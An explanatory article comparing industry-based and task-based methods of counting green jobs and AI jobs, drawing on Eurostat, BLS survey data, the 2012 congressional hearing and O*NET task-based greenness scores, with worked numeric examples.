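# Classifying green jobs and AI jobs by industry or by task, and whom each method mislabels

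## Two ways to decide whether a job is green or AI-related

A green job is, loosely, one that helps protect the environment or save natural resources, and an AI job is one that has to do with artificial intelligence. Governments want to know how many of each their economies have, partly so that they can plan training, but neither term has an agreed definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, reviewed attempts to define green jobs in its report on local job creation, *The green transition and jobs* (2023). It found no universally accepted definition, and gave this as a reason why published estimates differ so widely.

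Most researchers decide whether a job is green or AI-related in one of two ways. Some pick a set of employers, such as wind-power firms, and label everyone who works there. Others pick a kind of work, such as installing solar panels, and label whoever does it, whatever the employer sells. Both methods count a turbine technician at a wind-power firm as green, but only the first counts the firm's accountant.

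### What statistical offices record about a job

Statistical offices keep two separate facts about a job: what the employer produces, and what the worker does.

An industry is a group of producers with a similar activity, such as electricity supply or banking. The United Nations maintains a world list of industries called ISIC, the European Union has its own version called NACE, and the United States, Canada and Mexico share one called NAICS. A statistical office usually gives the industry code to an establishment, meaning a single workplace of an employer, and everyone who works there shares that code, whatever their job. A power company with a wind farm in one county and a gas plant in the next can therefore hold two codes. Many countries instead classify whole enterprises or legal entities, according to the OECD, so the wind farm and the gas plant may share one code.

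The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, maintains the international list of occupations, ISCO, and the United States has its own, SOC. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. An accountant therefore has ISCO code 2411 at a wind-power firm, a bank or a steelworks, and an environmental engineer has code 2143 at all three.

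Occupation codes still depend partly on industry. Badre (2022), in *Revision of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)*, lists four things that distinguish one specialism from another, including the kind of goods or services produced. So ISCO has a group for operators of petroleum and natural gas refining plants, who work almost entirely in one industry. ISCO is also coarse, with 436 detailed groups for all the jobs in the world, and it is getting old. The current edition dates from 2008, and its successor is due in 2028. It has no group for machine-learning engineers, who build systems that learn from data. They would probably be classified as software developers, alongside people who write payroll programs.

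Occupations can be broken down further into tasks and skills. A task is a piece of work, such as inspecting a turbine blade. Badre defines a skill as the ability to carry out the tasks and duties of a given job. The two mostly go together, and researchers tend to choose between them based on the data they have. Occupation databases list typical tasks, while job advertisements mostly list skills.

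### Top-down and bottom-up definitions

The OECD calls the employer-based method top-down. A top-down definition identifies green sectors or industries and treats all employment in them as green, regardless of occupation. A bottom-up definition starts from the occupation and depends on which tasks or skills it requires and how green they are. Plainer names for the two methods are industry-based and task-based. *Measuring "green" jobs in the Republic of Ireland* (De Vita, Goldrick-Kelly and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction but calls the bottom-up method occupation-based. That name is a little narrow, since researchers can also identify tasks from individual job advertisements.

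The industry-based method has trouble mainly with ancillary workers, whose work supports an organisation without being specific to its product. The OECD gives accountants and security guards as examples. A top-down count includes them if their workplace has an environmental purpose, while a bottom-up count leaves them out because bookkeeping and guarding a gate are not green tasks.

Bottom-up definitions, which the OECD calls "sector-blind", count researchers who work on cutting a high-emitting firm's emissions, while top-down definitions exclude them along with the rest of the firm. Urban, Rizos and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Jobs for the Green Transition* that counts by sector may miss green jobs in places such as schools, hospitals and shops.

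The same two definitions apply to AI jobs. *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2024), a study of UK job advertisements, describes both. Under the top-down definition, everyone at a clean-energy company has a green job, even someone whose duties have nothing to do with the environment. Under the bottom-up definition, an employee of an AI company has an AI job only if their duties involve AI, such as training machine-learning models.

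A copywriter who uses a chatbot all day does not build AI, so a task-based definition has to specify whether using AI is enough to make a job AI-related. It also has to distinguish AI-related jobs from AI-exposed jobs, whose tasks AI could perform or change. A translator's job may be highly exposed to AI even if the translator never uses it.

### Four kinds of worker

Two yes-or-no questions, one about the employer and one about the tasks, sort workers into four cells. The people in them are illustrations.

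| | Green or AI tasks | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Green or AI employer** | Turbine technician at a wind-power firm; engineer who trains models at an AI company | Accountant at the wind-power firm; receptionist at the AI company |
| **Other employer** | Emissions engineer at a steelworks; machine-learning engineer at a bank | Furnace operator at the steelworks; teller at the bank |

An industry-based definition labels everyone who works in a green or AI industry, while a task-based definition labels everyone who does green or AI tasks. Under both, the turbine technician has a green job and the furnace operator does not. The results differ only for workers who meet one criterion but not the other. The accountant and the receptionist are labeled only by industry, and the emissions engineer and the bank's machine-learning engineer only by task.

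The industry-based and task-based methods can produce the same total while counting different workers. In an invented town with 1,000 workers, 30 do green tasks for green employers, 20 do other tasks for green employers, and 20 do green tasks for other employers. The industry-based method counts the first and second groups, and the task-based method counts the first and third, so each total is 50, or 5% of the town's employment. Yet the methods classify 40 people differently. The gap between the totals is the difference in size between the second and third groups, whereas the number of people classified differently is their sum. A close match between two published totals is therefore weak evidence that the methods behind them label the same workers.

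The bottom-right cell holds everyone whom neither definition labels, so it groups jobs as different as nurse and furnace operator. Most of these workers do the environment no particular harm. De Vita and colleagues call jobs that neither improve nor damage the environment directly "grey", and find many of them in education and health.

An employer or a job can also be only partly green or AI-related. A manufacturer may make solar panels as a sideline, and an engineer may spend one day a week on emissions. Anyone counting these jobs has to choose a cut-off or count fractions of jobs.

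### What "mislabelled" means

A false positive is a job that a definition wrongly includes, and a false negative is one that it wrongly omits. Both depend on which jobs the count is meant to cover. Including the accountant at a wind firm, for example, is a mistake only if the count is meant to leave accountants out. There are at least two reasonable choices of which jobs to cover, and the accountant counts under one but not the other.

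One possible aim is to count the jobs that an activity supports. A regional government assessing what would happen if its wind-power firms closed should care about the accountant as much as the technician, because both would lose their jobs. The same applies to the receptionist at an AI company that fails. For this purpose, a task-based definition produces false negatives because it leaves out back-office staff. It also produces false positives, such as the emissions engineer whose wages come from selling steel.

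The industry-based definition fits this target better, but imperfectly. The OECD gives the example of a recycling company that outsources its accounting department to a specialist accounting firm. The accountants drop out of the green count, though they may be doing the same books for the same company. If the aim is to count jobs that recycling supports, they are now false negatives. This is hard to fix because the argument for counting the company's own accountants also applies to jobs at its suppliers, and then to jobs at their suppliers. The ILO statistician Stoevska (2019) puts jobs at suppliers in a separate category, outside the environmental sector and "created thanks to greening". That seems cleaner, since readers can then include or exclude them.

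The other target is work whose content is green or AI-related. This target suits a ministry that plans training courses, or a government that wants to know how many people in the country can build AI systems. Measured against it, the accountant and the receptionist are false positives of the industry-based definition, and the emissions engineer and the bank's machine-learning engineer are false negatives. A task-based definition classifies all four correctly if the researcher knows what each of them does. Usually the researcher does not, and relies instead on the typical tasks of the occupation, which introduces different errors.

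A job can count as green by industry or by task without benefiting the environment overall. The UK's Office for National Statistics gives the example of someone who works in environmental education and flies frequently for the job. Both definitions would probably count that job as green, whatever its net effect. The office doubts that one definition can serve every purpose and thinks the best choice is likely to depend on the question, which seems right.

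### The ILO's combined definition, and decent work

The ILO has tried to cover both targets. Its *Proposals for the statistical definition and measurement of green jobs* (2013) defines employment in the environmental sector as the sum of two groups. The first is people who work in producing environmental goods and services for others to use. If an establishment produces nothing else, its whole staff counts, including clerks and machine operators. The second is workers whose duties make their own establishment's production cleaner or less wasteful, for example in mining and steel. This definition covers three of the four cells and leaves out only the furnace operator.

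The ILO proposals tie the production group to characteristics of the establishment and the cleaner-processes group to characteristics of the job, such as skills and tasks. This roughly matches the top-down and bottom-up distinction. Apostel and Barslund (2024), in *Measuring and characterising green jobs*, separate the question of whether greenness lies in the output or the process from the question of whether the researcher measures it through the employer or the occupation. For instance, a survey could ask a steelworks how many of its staff work on cutting emissions, which would place greenness in the process but measure it through the employer.

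The ILO also requires a green job to be decent work, with adequate pay, safe conditions, social protection and respect for workers' rights. Stoevska, who helped to prepare the 2013 proposals, defines green jobs as the part of environmental employment that qualifies as decent work. A turbine technician's job can fail this test even when the tasks and the employer are green, for example if the firm sends technicians up the tower without proper harnesses.

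A job in any of the four cells may or may not be decent, and checking for this makes counting harder. The Office for National Statistics points out that "decent" has no single definition either. It also cites researchers who worry about the effect of a decency requirement in poorer countries, where a job that lifts someone out of poverty may be worth having even if it falls short of the standard. The ILO sensibly proposes separate statistics on environmental employment and decent work, which users can combine if they wish. Most published counts of green jobs do not test for decency.

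Even people who cite the ILO disagree about whether a wind firm's accountant has a green job. Development Asia's *4 Rounds of Discussion on Green Skills* (2026), a set of slides for a policy discussion, lists three conditions for a green job under the international statistical definition: the job is in the environmental sector, it is decent work, and the worker spends a substantial share of working time on environmental tasks, with half as the suggested minimum. Read literally, the last condition excludes the accountant, whom the 2013 proposals include.

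## Green jobs defined by what the employer produces

Most official counts of green jobs use the industry-based method. A statistical office decides which products are environmental, finds the employers that make them, and counts the people whose work goes into making them. The main international framework for this is the environmental goods and services sector (EGSS), which is part of the United Nations standard for environmental accounts. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes EGSS figures every year, but few countries outside Europe publish them, according to the Office for National Statistics.

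### The environmental goods and services sector

The environmental goods and services sector (EGSS) covers environmental protection and resource management. Environmental protection means preventing or cleaning up pollution and other damage, and includes sewage treatment. Resource management means keeping natural resources from running out, and includes renewable energy production. The sector also includes growing organic vegetables, making electric cars and restoring old mines.

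A product belongs to the environmental goods and services sector (EGSS) if it has an environmental purpose. Eurostat's article on the member states, *Environmental economy* (2026), acknowledges that the line between environmental and conventional products is hard to draw. Statisticians consider a product's actual effect on the environment and its technical features, and an EU regulation gives them an indicative list to work from. Judging each product makes EGSS more exact than labelling whole industries. If a car factory makes both petrol and electric models, only the work on the electric ones should count.

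Employment in the environmental goods and services sector (EGSS) means the people engaged in producing those goods and services. Eurostat measures it in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one job. Like other industry-based counts, the EGSS count includes a wind-power firm's accountant.

Eurostat's companion article on employment and growth, *Environmental economy* (2026), gives the latest count as 5.8 million full-time equivalents in 2023, up from 3.6 million in 2014. Much of the growth was in construction, which rose from 0.7 million to 1.6 million over the same period and is now the sector's largest employer, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU green economy employment continues to grow* (2026). Green construction work includes putting up energy-efficient buildings and renewable power plants.

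The sector's share of all EU jobs is less certain. The European Environment Agency's *Employment in the environmental goods and services sector* (2025) gives the latest published figure, 3.1% for 2022, based on 6.67 million full-time equivalents. Eurostat has since cut the 2022 count to 5.6 million, the figure in Cyprus Mail's *Green economy employment surges across EU* (2026). Dividing the new count by the same total employment gives about 2.6% for 2022. The 2023 share would be about 2.7% if total employment hardly changed.

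A revision of more than a million jobs is large for a sector of this size. An earlier edition of the European Environment Agency's indicator had put 2021 at 5.2 million, so a comparison of the two editions would have shown green employment rising by 28% in a year. A change of method may explain part of the later cut. In February 2026 Eurostat described its EU totals as its own estimates, based on trade, labour, energy and other statistics because some countries did not yet cover the sector fully. In April it described them as the direct sum of the countries' figures.

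### Why renewable power is hard to isolate

Industry codes are most useful when all the employers under a code make the same kind of product. They work poorly for electricity because the edition of NACE behind these figures has a single class for generating it, whatever the fuel, so a wind-farm operator and a coal-plant operator share a code. A newer edition gives renewable generation its own class, but the counts up to 2023 predate it. The published EGSS tables are even coarser, dividing employment among 21 broad sections of the economy, and the section for electricity also includes gas and steam supply.

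When a company generates electricity from both renewable sources and fossil fuels, statisticians have to estimate how many of its workers have green jobs. One possible method is to apply the renewable share of its electricity to its workforce. If a company has 1,000 workers and generates 40% of its electricity from wind, this method counts 400 green jobs. But if the wind farms employ 200 people and the gas plants employ 800, the estimate is twice the true number. The Office for National Statistics says that its figures for the environmental goods and services sector (EGSS) require modelling in some cases and that their quality varies by activity.

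Much of the work in renewable energy also takes place outside the electricity industry. Turbine makers are manufacturers, and rooftop solar installers are usually in construction. Eurostat's renewable energy sector includes both, along with related research, consultancy and management. Countries may differ in which of these activities they count. Eurostat reports that renewable energy production in Spain added more than €14.4 billion of value in 2023 with only 23,706 full-time equivalents, or about €606,000 per job. The figure for the EU's renewable energy sector as a whole was €82,900. Eurostat lists energy prices, subsidies and the range of activities covered among the possible reasons for such gaps. A seven-fold gap is hard to explain without differences in the activities covered. Power plants produce a lot of value with few people, so a country that counts mainly plants will report few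 jobs and very high value per job.

The boundary also changes which jobs a figure for one technology includes. The Brussels Times' *Clean-tech jobs surge in EU, but diversity and skills gaps persist* (2026) reports a European Environment Agency estimate that EU wind energy had 273,500 direct jobs in 2023. About 77% were in downstream operations, which include maintenance and contracting but also sales administration.

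The United States has finer codes, with separate industries for wind, solar, nuclear and other kinds of generation, but they solve only part of the problem. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 2,724 private-sector jobs in wind generation in 2011 and 522 in solar generation. Those figures include the people who run wind and solar plants but leave out everyone who made or installed the equipment.

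### The American survey of green goods and services

The BLS figures come from the most detailed attempt so far to count green jobs by asking employers what they sell. Congress had passed a Green Jobs Act in 2007 and funded green job training in the 2009 stimulus package, but nobody had reliable numbers. The bureau received funds to produce them from the 2010 fiscal year. Sommers, then one of its assistant commissioners, explains its method in *BLS green jobs overview* (2013).

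The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts a job as green if the business produces goods or services that benefit the environment or conserve natural resources, or if the worker's duties involve making the establishment's own production cleaner or less wasteful. The ILO's definition of environmental employment has much the same two-part structure. BLS measured the two parts separately, using a survey of output for the first and a survey of workers' duties for the second. It warned users not to add the results because an unknown number of jobs would appear in both.

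BLS considered a list of green occupations but decided that whether a job is green should depend on the environmental effect of the product, service or activity, which cannot be determined from the occupation alone. It also left out wages, safety and other aspects of job quality, although several people who commented on the draft wanted them included. Including safety, for example, would have meant deciding how safe a job must be to count as green, and the bureau thought such judgments were incompatible with an objective definition.

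The bureau adopted a fairly strict rule for products, counting each as green only in the industry where its environmental benefit arises. An organic farm therefore produces a green good, but the factory that processes the crop and the shop that sells it do not. Steel with recycled content counts at the mill that melts the scrap, but filing cabinets made from that steel at another factory do not. Nuclear power counts because it emits less greenhouse gas than most other major sources of electricity. Where green and ordinary products look alike, the bureau relied on existing labels, such as Energy Star for efficient appliances.

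The Bureau of Labor Statistics went through all 1,194 detailed industries in the American classification and picked 333 that might produce something green. These industries employed 25.9 million people in 2011, a fifth of all wage and salary workers. The list included almost all of construction but none of health care, which had more than 18 million workers. The bureau then sampled about 120,000 establishments and asked each what it produced. The results implied that 81.6% of establishments in the candidate industries had no green output.

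The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.1 million green jobs in 2010, or 2.4% of employment, in its first survey. In its second, it counted 3.4 million in 2011, or 2.6%. The bureau put the increase at 157,746 rather than 300,000 because it had revised the 2010 figure to 3.24 million. It published the 2011 results in March 2013, in what it calls its "second and final" release.

Even the corrected increase includes existing jobs newly counted as green, so it doesn't measure job creation. Green jobs in construction grew by 101,932 between 2010 and 2011, while total employment in private construction fell by 16,454. Builders earned a larger share of their revenue from products that met green standards, partly because new buildings increasingly had to meet them, so the survey counted more of the existing work as green.

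### Counting jobs by share of revenue

A business that sells only solar panels is simple to count. One that sells solar panels and gas boilers is harder, and BLS first tested whether employers could report how many of their staff worked on green products. Mostly they could not. Many employees worked on both kinds of product, and office staff did not belong to any product in particular. Employers did know where their revenue came from, so the bureau borrowed a rule from Statistics Canada:

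green jobs = total staff × green share of revenue

The survey counts 60 green jobs at a firm with 200 staff and 30% green revenue. This is right only if a dollar of green sales takes as much labour as a dollar of other sales. If the green line employs half the staff, the true figure is 100 and the survey misses 40 jobs.

The size of the error depends on how labour-intensive the green line is compared with the rest of the business. Let *r* be the green share of revenue, and let the green line need *k* times as many workers per dollar of revenue as the rest. The true green share of the staff is then *kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*). In this example *r* is 0.3 and *k* is about 2.3, which gives one half. A *k* of 2.3 is quite possible for a firm that insulates houses by hand and also resells expensive boilers, because insulation takes more labour per dollar of revenue. The survey can also overcount green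 jobs. It would still count 60 if the firm's green line were a mostly automated recycling plant with 30 workers.

Prices can also change the number of jobs counted as green. The same firm might earn $3 million from green products and $7 million from others. If the price of the other products drops until they bring in only $3 million, the green share of revenue rises from 30% to 50% and the count of green jobs rises from 60 to 100, although nobody has been hired or changed tasks.

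Sommers calls the use of revenue to apportion jobs perhaps the survey's most significant limitation, but it affects at most 41% of the green jobs counted in 2010, or about 1.3 million. The other 59% were in establishments with only green output, where every job counts as green. Some of the 1.3 million were in government offices and nonprofits without sales, which reported a share of staff instead. Errors in opposite directions will partly cancel out, although nobody knows by how much. If green output tends to need more labour than other output for the same revenue, the national total is too low.

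The rule also doesn't identify which workers hold the green jobs. The 60 green jobs in the example come from counting 30% of every job at the firm, including the accountant's and that of a person who installs solar panels all day. BLS was uncomfortable with this when publishing data on occupations, because 70% of the solar installers at such a firm would have appeared as non-green. It therefore reported occupations separately for establishments with all, some or no green output.

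### Who works in an all-green establishment

Figures for all-green establishments are the best evidence of whom an industry-based count includes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Green Goods and Services* (2012) covers 1.9 million jobs in such establishments in November 2011, about 28% of them in transport and material moving.

| Workers in all-green establishments, November 2011 | Jobs |
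| --- | --- |
| All transport and material moving occupations | 539,470 |
| – Drivers of school buses and buses for special clients | 174,450 |
| – Drivers of local transit and long-distance buses | 111,760 |
| – Collectors of rubbish and recycling | 56,930 |
| All production occupations | 208,180 |
| All office and administrative support occupations | 194,440 |
| – Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 30,470 |
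| Forest and conservation technicians | 56,620 |
| General and operations managers | 32,030 |
| Security guards in utilities | 5,270 |

School bus drivers are the largest occupation among green jobs defined this way. Utilities with only green output employed more security guards than power plant operators (4,530) or nuclear reactor operators (4,380). Many of the guards presumably worked at nuclear plants.

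Bus drivers and security guards can look equally out of place on a list of green jobs, but they are counted for different reasons. Bus drivers provide the service their employer sells, and they count because BLS decided that carrying people by bus is a green service. A task-based definition would also include them if it treated driving a bus as a green task, so an objection to counting them is an objection to the list of green products. Security guards are ancillary workers, who count only because the industry-based method includes everyone on the payroll.

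Which products count as green probably matters at least as much as whether ancillary workers are included. The two groups of bus drivers hold about 15% of the jobs in all-green establishments, and office and administrative support workers hold about 10%. The office figure understates the share of ancillary workers because it leaves out guards, cleaners and many managers. Even so, removing the office staff would have left about 1.7 million jobs, including most of the ones that surprised people.

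### The floor sweeper at the solar factory

These distinctions disappeared when the count became a political issue. In the spring of 2012 the Obama administration was citing green employment as a success, and its opponents searched the survey for jobs that seemed odd to call green. Kreutzer (2012) found many in *BLS Green Jobs Report*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Steel mills had more green jobs than any other manufacturing industry at the same level of classification, because they melt scrap. Used merchandise stores had 106,865 green jobs, and school and employee bus transport had 160,896. Servicing septic tanks and portable toilets accounted for more than 30 times as many green jobs as generating solar power for utilities.

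The last comparison is a little unfair, since it leaves out everyone who makes or installs solar panels, as Kreutzer himself notes for renewable power in general. His main point, which is stronger, is that green jobs policy could not have created most of these jobs, because American mills had been using more and more scrap for decades and no nuclear plant had been both licensed and built in 30 years. He concluded that the total was useless for measuring what such policy achieved. He is right, but this is an objection to how politicians used the number, since a count of existing jobs cannot show what caused them, whichever definition it uses.

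On 6 June 2012 the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the Labor Department's job figures. The committee's *Oversight Committee Examines Politicization of Job and Economic Data at Labor Department* (2012) had said the hearing would look at "questionable accounting methods" for green jobs. The Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, asked whether someone who sweeps the floor in a solar panel factory has a green job. John Galvin, the acting head of BLS, began to explain the two-part definition, but Issa cut him off. Galvin then said that if he were asked for the number of health care jobs, he would give the number of people employed in the health care industry. When Issa repeated his question about the sweeper, Galvin said yes.

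According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Galvin agreed under further questions from Issa that green jobs include those of a school bus driver, the person who puts gas in the bus, a clerk at a bicycle repair shop, a teenager at a used record shop, and an oil lobbyist who works on environmental issues. Galvin was unsure about bicycle shops and antique dealers, and Issa said both counted. Fox News reported that Issa said the department was stretching the definition for "clearly political purposes". Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the committee seemed more interested in attacking the bureau's methods than in putting people back to work.

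Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, defended the count that week. They had themselves estimated that there were 2.7 million green jobs, largely following the bureau's approach. In Brookings' *The Absurd Politics of Green Jobs Counting*, they wrote that Issa and Galvin were both misinformed about what the survey covered. In a longer version, The New Republic's *The Absurd Politics of Counting Green Jobs*, they said that BLS never surveyed gas stations, bicycle shops, antique stores or clothing stores, and counted used merchandise stores only for repairing Energy Star electronics. They also saw no reason to think that oil lobbyists counted.

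The Brookings researchers are partly right. According to Sommers, the bureau's list included only one retail industry, so it excluded ordinary bicycle shops and gas stations. The lobbyist example is doubtful at best, because the survey collected data on what an organisation produced, not on what an individual employee worked on.

Galvin and Issa, however, seem to have been closer to the truth about second-hand shops. Used merchandise stores, the only retail industry on the list, employed about 133,000 people in 2011 and had nearly 107,000 green jobs the year before, or about four-fifths of that total. Repairing efficient DVD players is unlikely to account for so large a share, and the American industry code for these stores also covers antiques and second-hand clothes. Galvin's explanation that the shops sell recycled goods fits the numbers much better, and the bureau's categories include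 reuse.

Whether the person who puts gas in a school bus has a green job depends on who employs them. Brookings argues that the survey did not count this person because it did not include gas stations, but that applies only to people who work at gas stations. A bus company may employ its own attendant at the depot, and if all the company's output is green, the survey counts its whole staff, including the attendant. All-green establishments in transport and warehousing had about 455,000 jobs, and more than a quarter of those were outside transport and material moving occupations.

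The two sides agreed on the facts about the floor sweeper. The New Republic article says the Brookings team also counted every employee of a company that makes only green products, including anyone who sweeps the floors.

### The argument for counting ancillary workers

Galvin's comparison with health care is a good argument, though it got little attention at the hearing. Official statistics on health care employment include hospital receptionists, cooks and cleaners, and hardly anyone finds this misleading. The same is true of figures on jobs in the car industry or banking. The Brookings researchers add that green jobs are not much harder to measure than jobs in oil and gas or biotechnology, which also cut across the usual industry codes.

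Ancillary jobs also grow with the business. If demand for solar panels doubles, a solar factory will probably need more cleaners and payroll clerks as well as more assemblers, so the cleaners and clerks belong in a count of the jobs that solar panels support.

Leaving them out would also require BLS to separate core from ancillary work, and it is not obvious where the line should go. All-green establishments employed 29,570 bus and truck mechanics and diesel engine specialists. A bus service depends on its mechanics, but repairing a diesel engine is not an obviously green task. Dispatchers are a similar case. By counting everyone, BLS avoided making hundreds of such decisions and did not have to rely on employers to identify which of their staff worked on green products, which they had been unable to do in testing.

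The weakness in Galvin's comparison is that "health care employment" clearly refers to an industry, while "green job" sounds like a description of the work. Had Issa asked whether someone who sweeps the floor at a solar factory works in the solar industry, a yes would not have sounded ridiculous. The survey's title, Green Goods and Services, was more accurate than "green jobs," the phrase politicians preferred.

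The difference matters most for training. At the same hearing, Jane Oates, who ran the department's employment and training programs, described places where people expected wind farms to bring hundreds or thousands of jobs and were shocked to learn that the farms needed three technicians per shift. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, had visited a huge wind farm that employed 12 people. A college can't use an industry total, even an accurate one, to decide how many turbine technicians to train, because the total also includes workers such as bookkeepers.

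### Jobs that the industry-based count misses

Outsourcing becomes a bigger problem if we accept the argument for including ancillary workers, because the count includes them only while they are on the payroll of a firm with green output. If a recycling firm with 100 staff moves its five accountants to an outside accounting firm, the number of green jobs falls from 100 to 95, though nobody's work has changed. The loss per job moved is smaller in a firm with mixed output. If the firm with 200 staff and 30% green revenue outsources 20 support jobs, its count drops from 60 to 54.

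Outsourcing can distort comparisons over time and between countries. If recyclers in one country employ their own guards, cleaners and accountants and recyclers in another hire contractors, the first country will appear to have more green jobs for the same amount of recycling. A large company can create a similar problem by moving its office staff to a separate head office, which is an establishment with its own industry code. BLS dealt with part of this by putting head offices on its list, and counted 69,310 green jobs there in 2011, but it had no comparable remedy for contractors.

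The survey also missed green products that were a sideline in an unlisted industry. BLS gives each establishment the industry code for whatever makes up most of its output by value. If that code was not among the 333 listed, the bureau did not send a questionnaire or count any green jobs there. For example, the survey would have missed a hospital that sold surplus power from its own solar panels.

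Each such case is small, but the unlisted industries employed 103 million people. If one in 200 of those jobs went into green products, the survey missed about 500,000, a sixth of its 2010 total. Nobody knows the real rate, but British evidence suggests that sidelines are common, at least in the industries where low-carbon work occurs. The Office for National Statistics surveys businesses about low-carbon and renewable energy activity, whatever their main purpose, and finds that many do some of this work but few do nothing else. The drawback is cost, since most firms in such a sample will have nothing to report. BLS also left out the self-employed, so its count included the secretary of a solar installation company but not a solar installer who worked alone.

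BLS deliberately left a larger group out of the output survey, the people who cut pollution inside ordinary firms. That survey did not cover how an establishment made its products. These workers fell under the second part of the BLS definition, which the survey of workers' duties covered. EGSS can include some of them, because its accounts allow for environmental services that a firm produces for its own use, such as treating its own waste. But Eurostat requires countries to report only what producers sell on the market, and reporting the rest is voluntary. An engineer who runs a factory's waste treatment may therefore count in one member state but not in another.

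An output survey provides little information about a worker like the emissions engineer in the earlier steelworks example. If the mill makes all its steel from iron ore, the engineer counts as zero green jobs. If half the mill's revenue comes from steel with recycled content, every worker there counts as half a green job, whether emissions engineer or furnace operator.

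## Green jobs defined by the tasks of an occupation

The most direct way to count green jobs by task is to ask employers how their workers spend their time. BLS did this in its survey of workers' duties, which looked for people who cut pollution or waste at their own workplaces. Most researchers have no such survey, so they work out how green each occupation is from a list of its typical tasks, then look up how many people work in it.

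### Asking employers what their workers do

BLS sent its survey of duties to about 35,000 establishments, and 70% responded. It sampled every industry except private households, since almost any workplace can save energy or cut waste. BLS listed six kinds of green practice and asked each establishment which ones it used. It then asked how many employees spent more than half their time researching, installing, maintaining or using those practices, or training colleagues in them.

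The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Green Technologies and Practices* (2012) found that in August 2011 about 854,700 workers, or 0.7% of US employment, spent more than half their time on green practices. Three-quarters of establishments used at least one green practice, but many of these practices, such as using a programmable thermostat, take hardly any labour.

Sommers explains that BLS chose the half-time rule to leave out people whose green duties are incidental, such as office workers who sort their recycling. The rule also leaves out people whose green duties are substantial but take less than half the week. For example, ten engineers who each spend two days of a five-day week on cutting emissions do the equivalent of four full-time green jobs, but the survey doesn't count any of the engineers.

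Janitors and cleaners were the largest occupation in the count, with 56,700 jobs, followed by heating and air-conditioning mechanics with 37,300. Cleaners appear in both BLS surveys, but for different reasons. The survey of products counted Issa's floor sweeper because the factory made solar panels. The survey of duties counted a cleaner, whether at a solar factory or a bank, only if the employer reported that green practices took up most of the cleaner's time. The form gave collecting and recycling waste as an example of a green practice, which may explain many of the 56,700 jobs. Employers had to decide for themselves whether emptying recycling bins made a cleaner's job green, and they probably did not all decide the same way.

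The 0.7% covers only part of all green work. A technician at a wind farm falls under the survey of products because the farm sells the electricity. So does a contractor who installs efficient lighting in someone else's building, because BLS asked establishments only about their own employees. BLS warned users not to treat the two surveys' results as the low and high ends of a range, since they measure different things.

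### The O*NET lists of green occupations and tasks

BLS has since discontinued its green jobs programme. Most task-based studies, including those on other countries, rely instead on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations, based mostly on surveys of workers and experts in each occupation.

O*NET's developers began their work on green jobs with sectors rather than tasks. An archived O*NET page, *The Green Economy*, lists the 12 sectors in which they looked for green activity, from recycling to energy trading. The renewable energy sector also covers oil, coal, gas and nuclear power where the technology is becoming greener. The standard task-based method therefore depends on an earlier judgement about which parts of the economy are green.

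From this research the developers drew up a list of 204 occupations. O*NET's *Green Occupations* divides them into three groups.

| Group | Effect of the green economy | Examples | Green tasks listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New and emerging | Creates a new occupation | Wind energy engineers, solar panel installers | Yes |
| Enhanced skills | Changes the work of an existing occupation significantly | Roofers, architects | Yes |
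| Increased demand | Raises demand for an existing occupation without changing the work much | Electricians, customer service representatives | No |

For the new and enhanced groups, the developers also listed 1,386 individual green tasks, such as conducting environmental audits, in O*NET's *Green Task Statements*. Sheet metal workers, for example, have 6 green tasks, including making parts for wind turbines, and 18 other tasks. Researchers treat every task not on the list as non-green, including all the tasks of the increased-demand group, which the developers never sorted. The list dates from 2019 at the latest, and nobody has updated it since.

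### Turning tasks into a score

The economist Francesco Vona and his co-authors turned these lists into a number for each occupation. Vona (2021), in *Labour Markets and the Green Transition*, a guide for the European Commission, defines it as follows:

greenness score = number of green tasks ÷ total number of tasks

Sheet metal workers score 0.25 because 6 of their 24 tasks are green. Supply chain managers score 0.31 because 9 of their 29 tasks are green, including reviewing the carbon footprints of storage companies. Environmental engineers and solar panel installers score 1. Accountants score 0 wherever they work, even at a wind-power firm.

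This formula gives every task the same weight, whether it is central to the job or marginal. One alternative is to count only the tasks that the database marks as core, as *Going Green* (2022), a study of Argentina, does in one of its three measures. Another is to weight each task by its importance rating:

weighted score = sum of ratings for green tasks ÷ sum of ratings for all tasks

An occupation with 3 green tasks out of 20 has an unweighted score of 0.15. If the green tasks are each rated 4 and the others 3, the weighted score is 12/63, or 0.19. If the green tasks are each rated 2 and the others 4, the weighted score is 6/74, or 0.08.

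Weighting tasks can change a single occupation's score a good deal, but it seems to matter much less across the whole economy. Vona finds an extremely high correlation between weighted and unweighted scores and considers the weights unnecessary. The OECD also gets much the same results either way and prefers unweighted scores because many tasks have no rating.

A score between 0 and 1 can mean two things. If car mechanics score 0.3, each mechanic may spend about 30% of their time on hybrid cars, or three in ten may work only on hybrids while the rest never do. Vona accepts both readings, and both give the same national total. But the score can't be used to identify which mechanics have green jobs.

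### Turning scores into a number of jobs

Researchers use the scores to count jobs in two main ways. The first counts each worker as a fraction of a green job. Adding up the fractions and dividing by total employment gives the green intensity of employment:

green intensity = sum over all occupations of (greenness score × occupation's share of employment)

Under the second method, the OECD calls an occupation green if at least 10% of its tasks are green, and counts everyone in it as having a "green-task job". The table applies both methods to four invented occupations with 1,000 workers each.

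| Green tasks | Score | Green jobs with the 10% cut-off | Green jobs by intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 out of 20 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 out of 20 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 1 out of 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 out of 20 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **All four** | | **2,000 (50%)** | **1,200 (30%)** |

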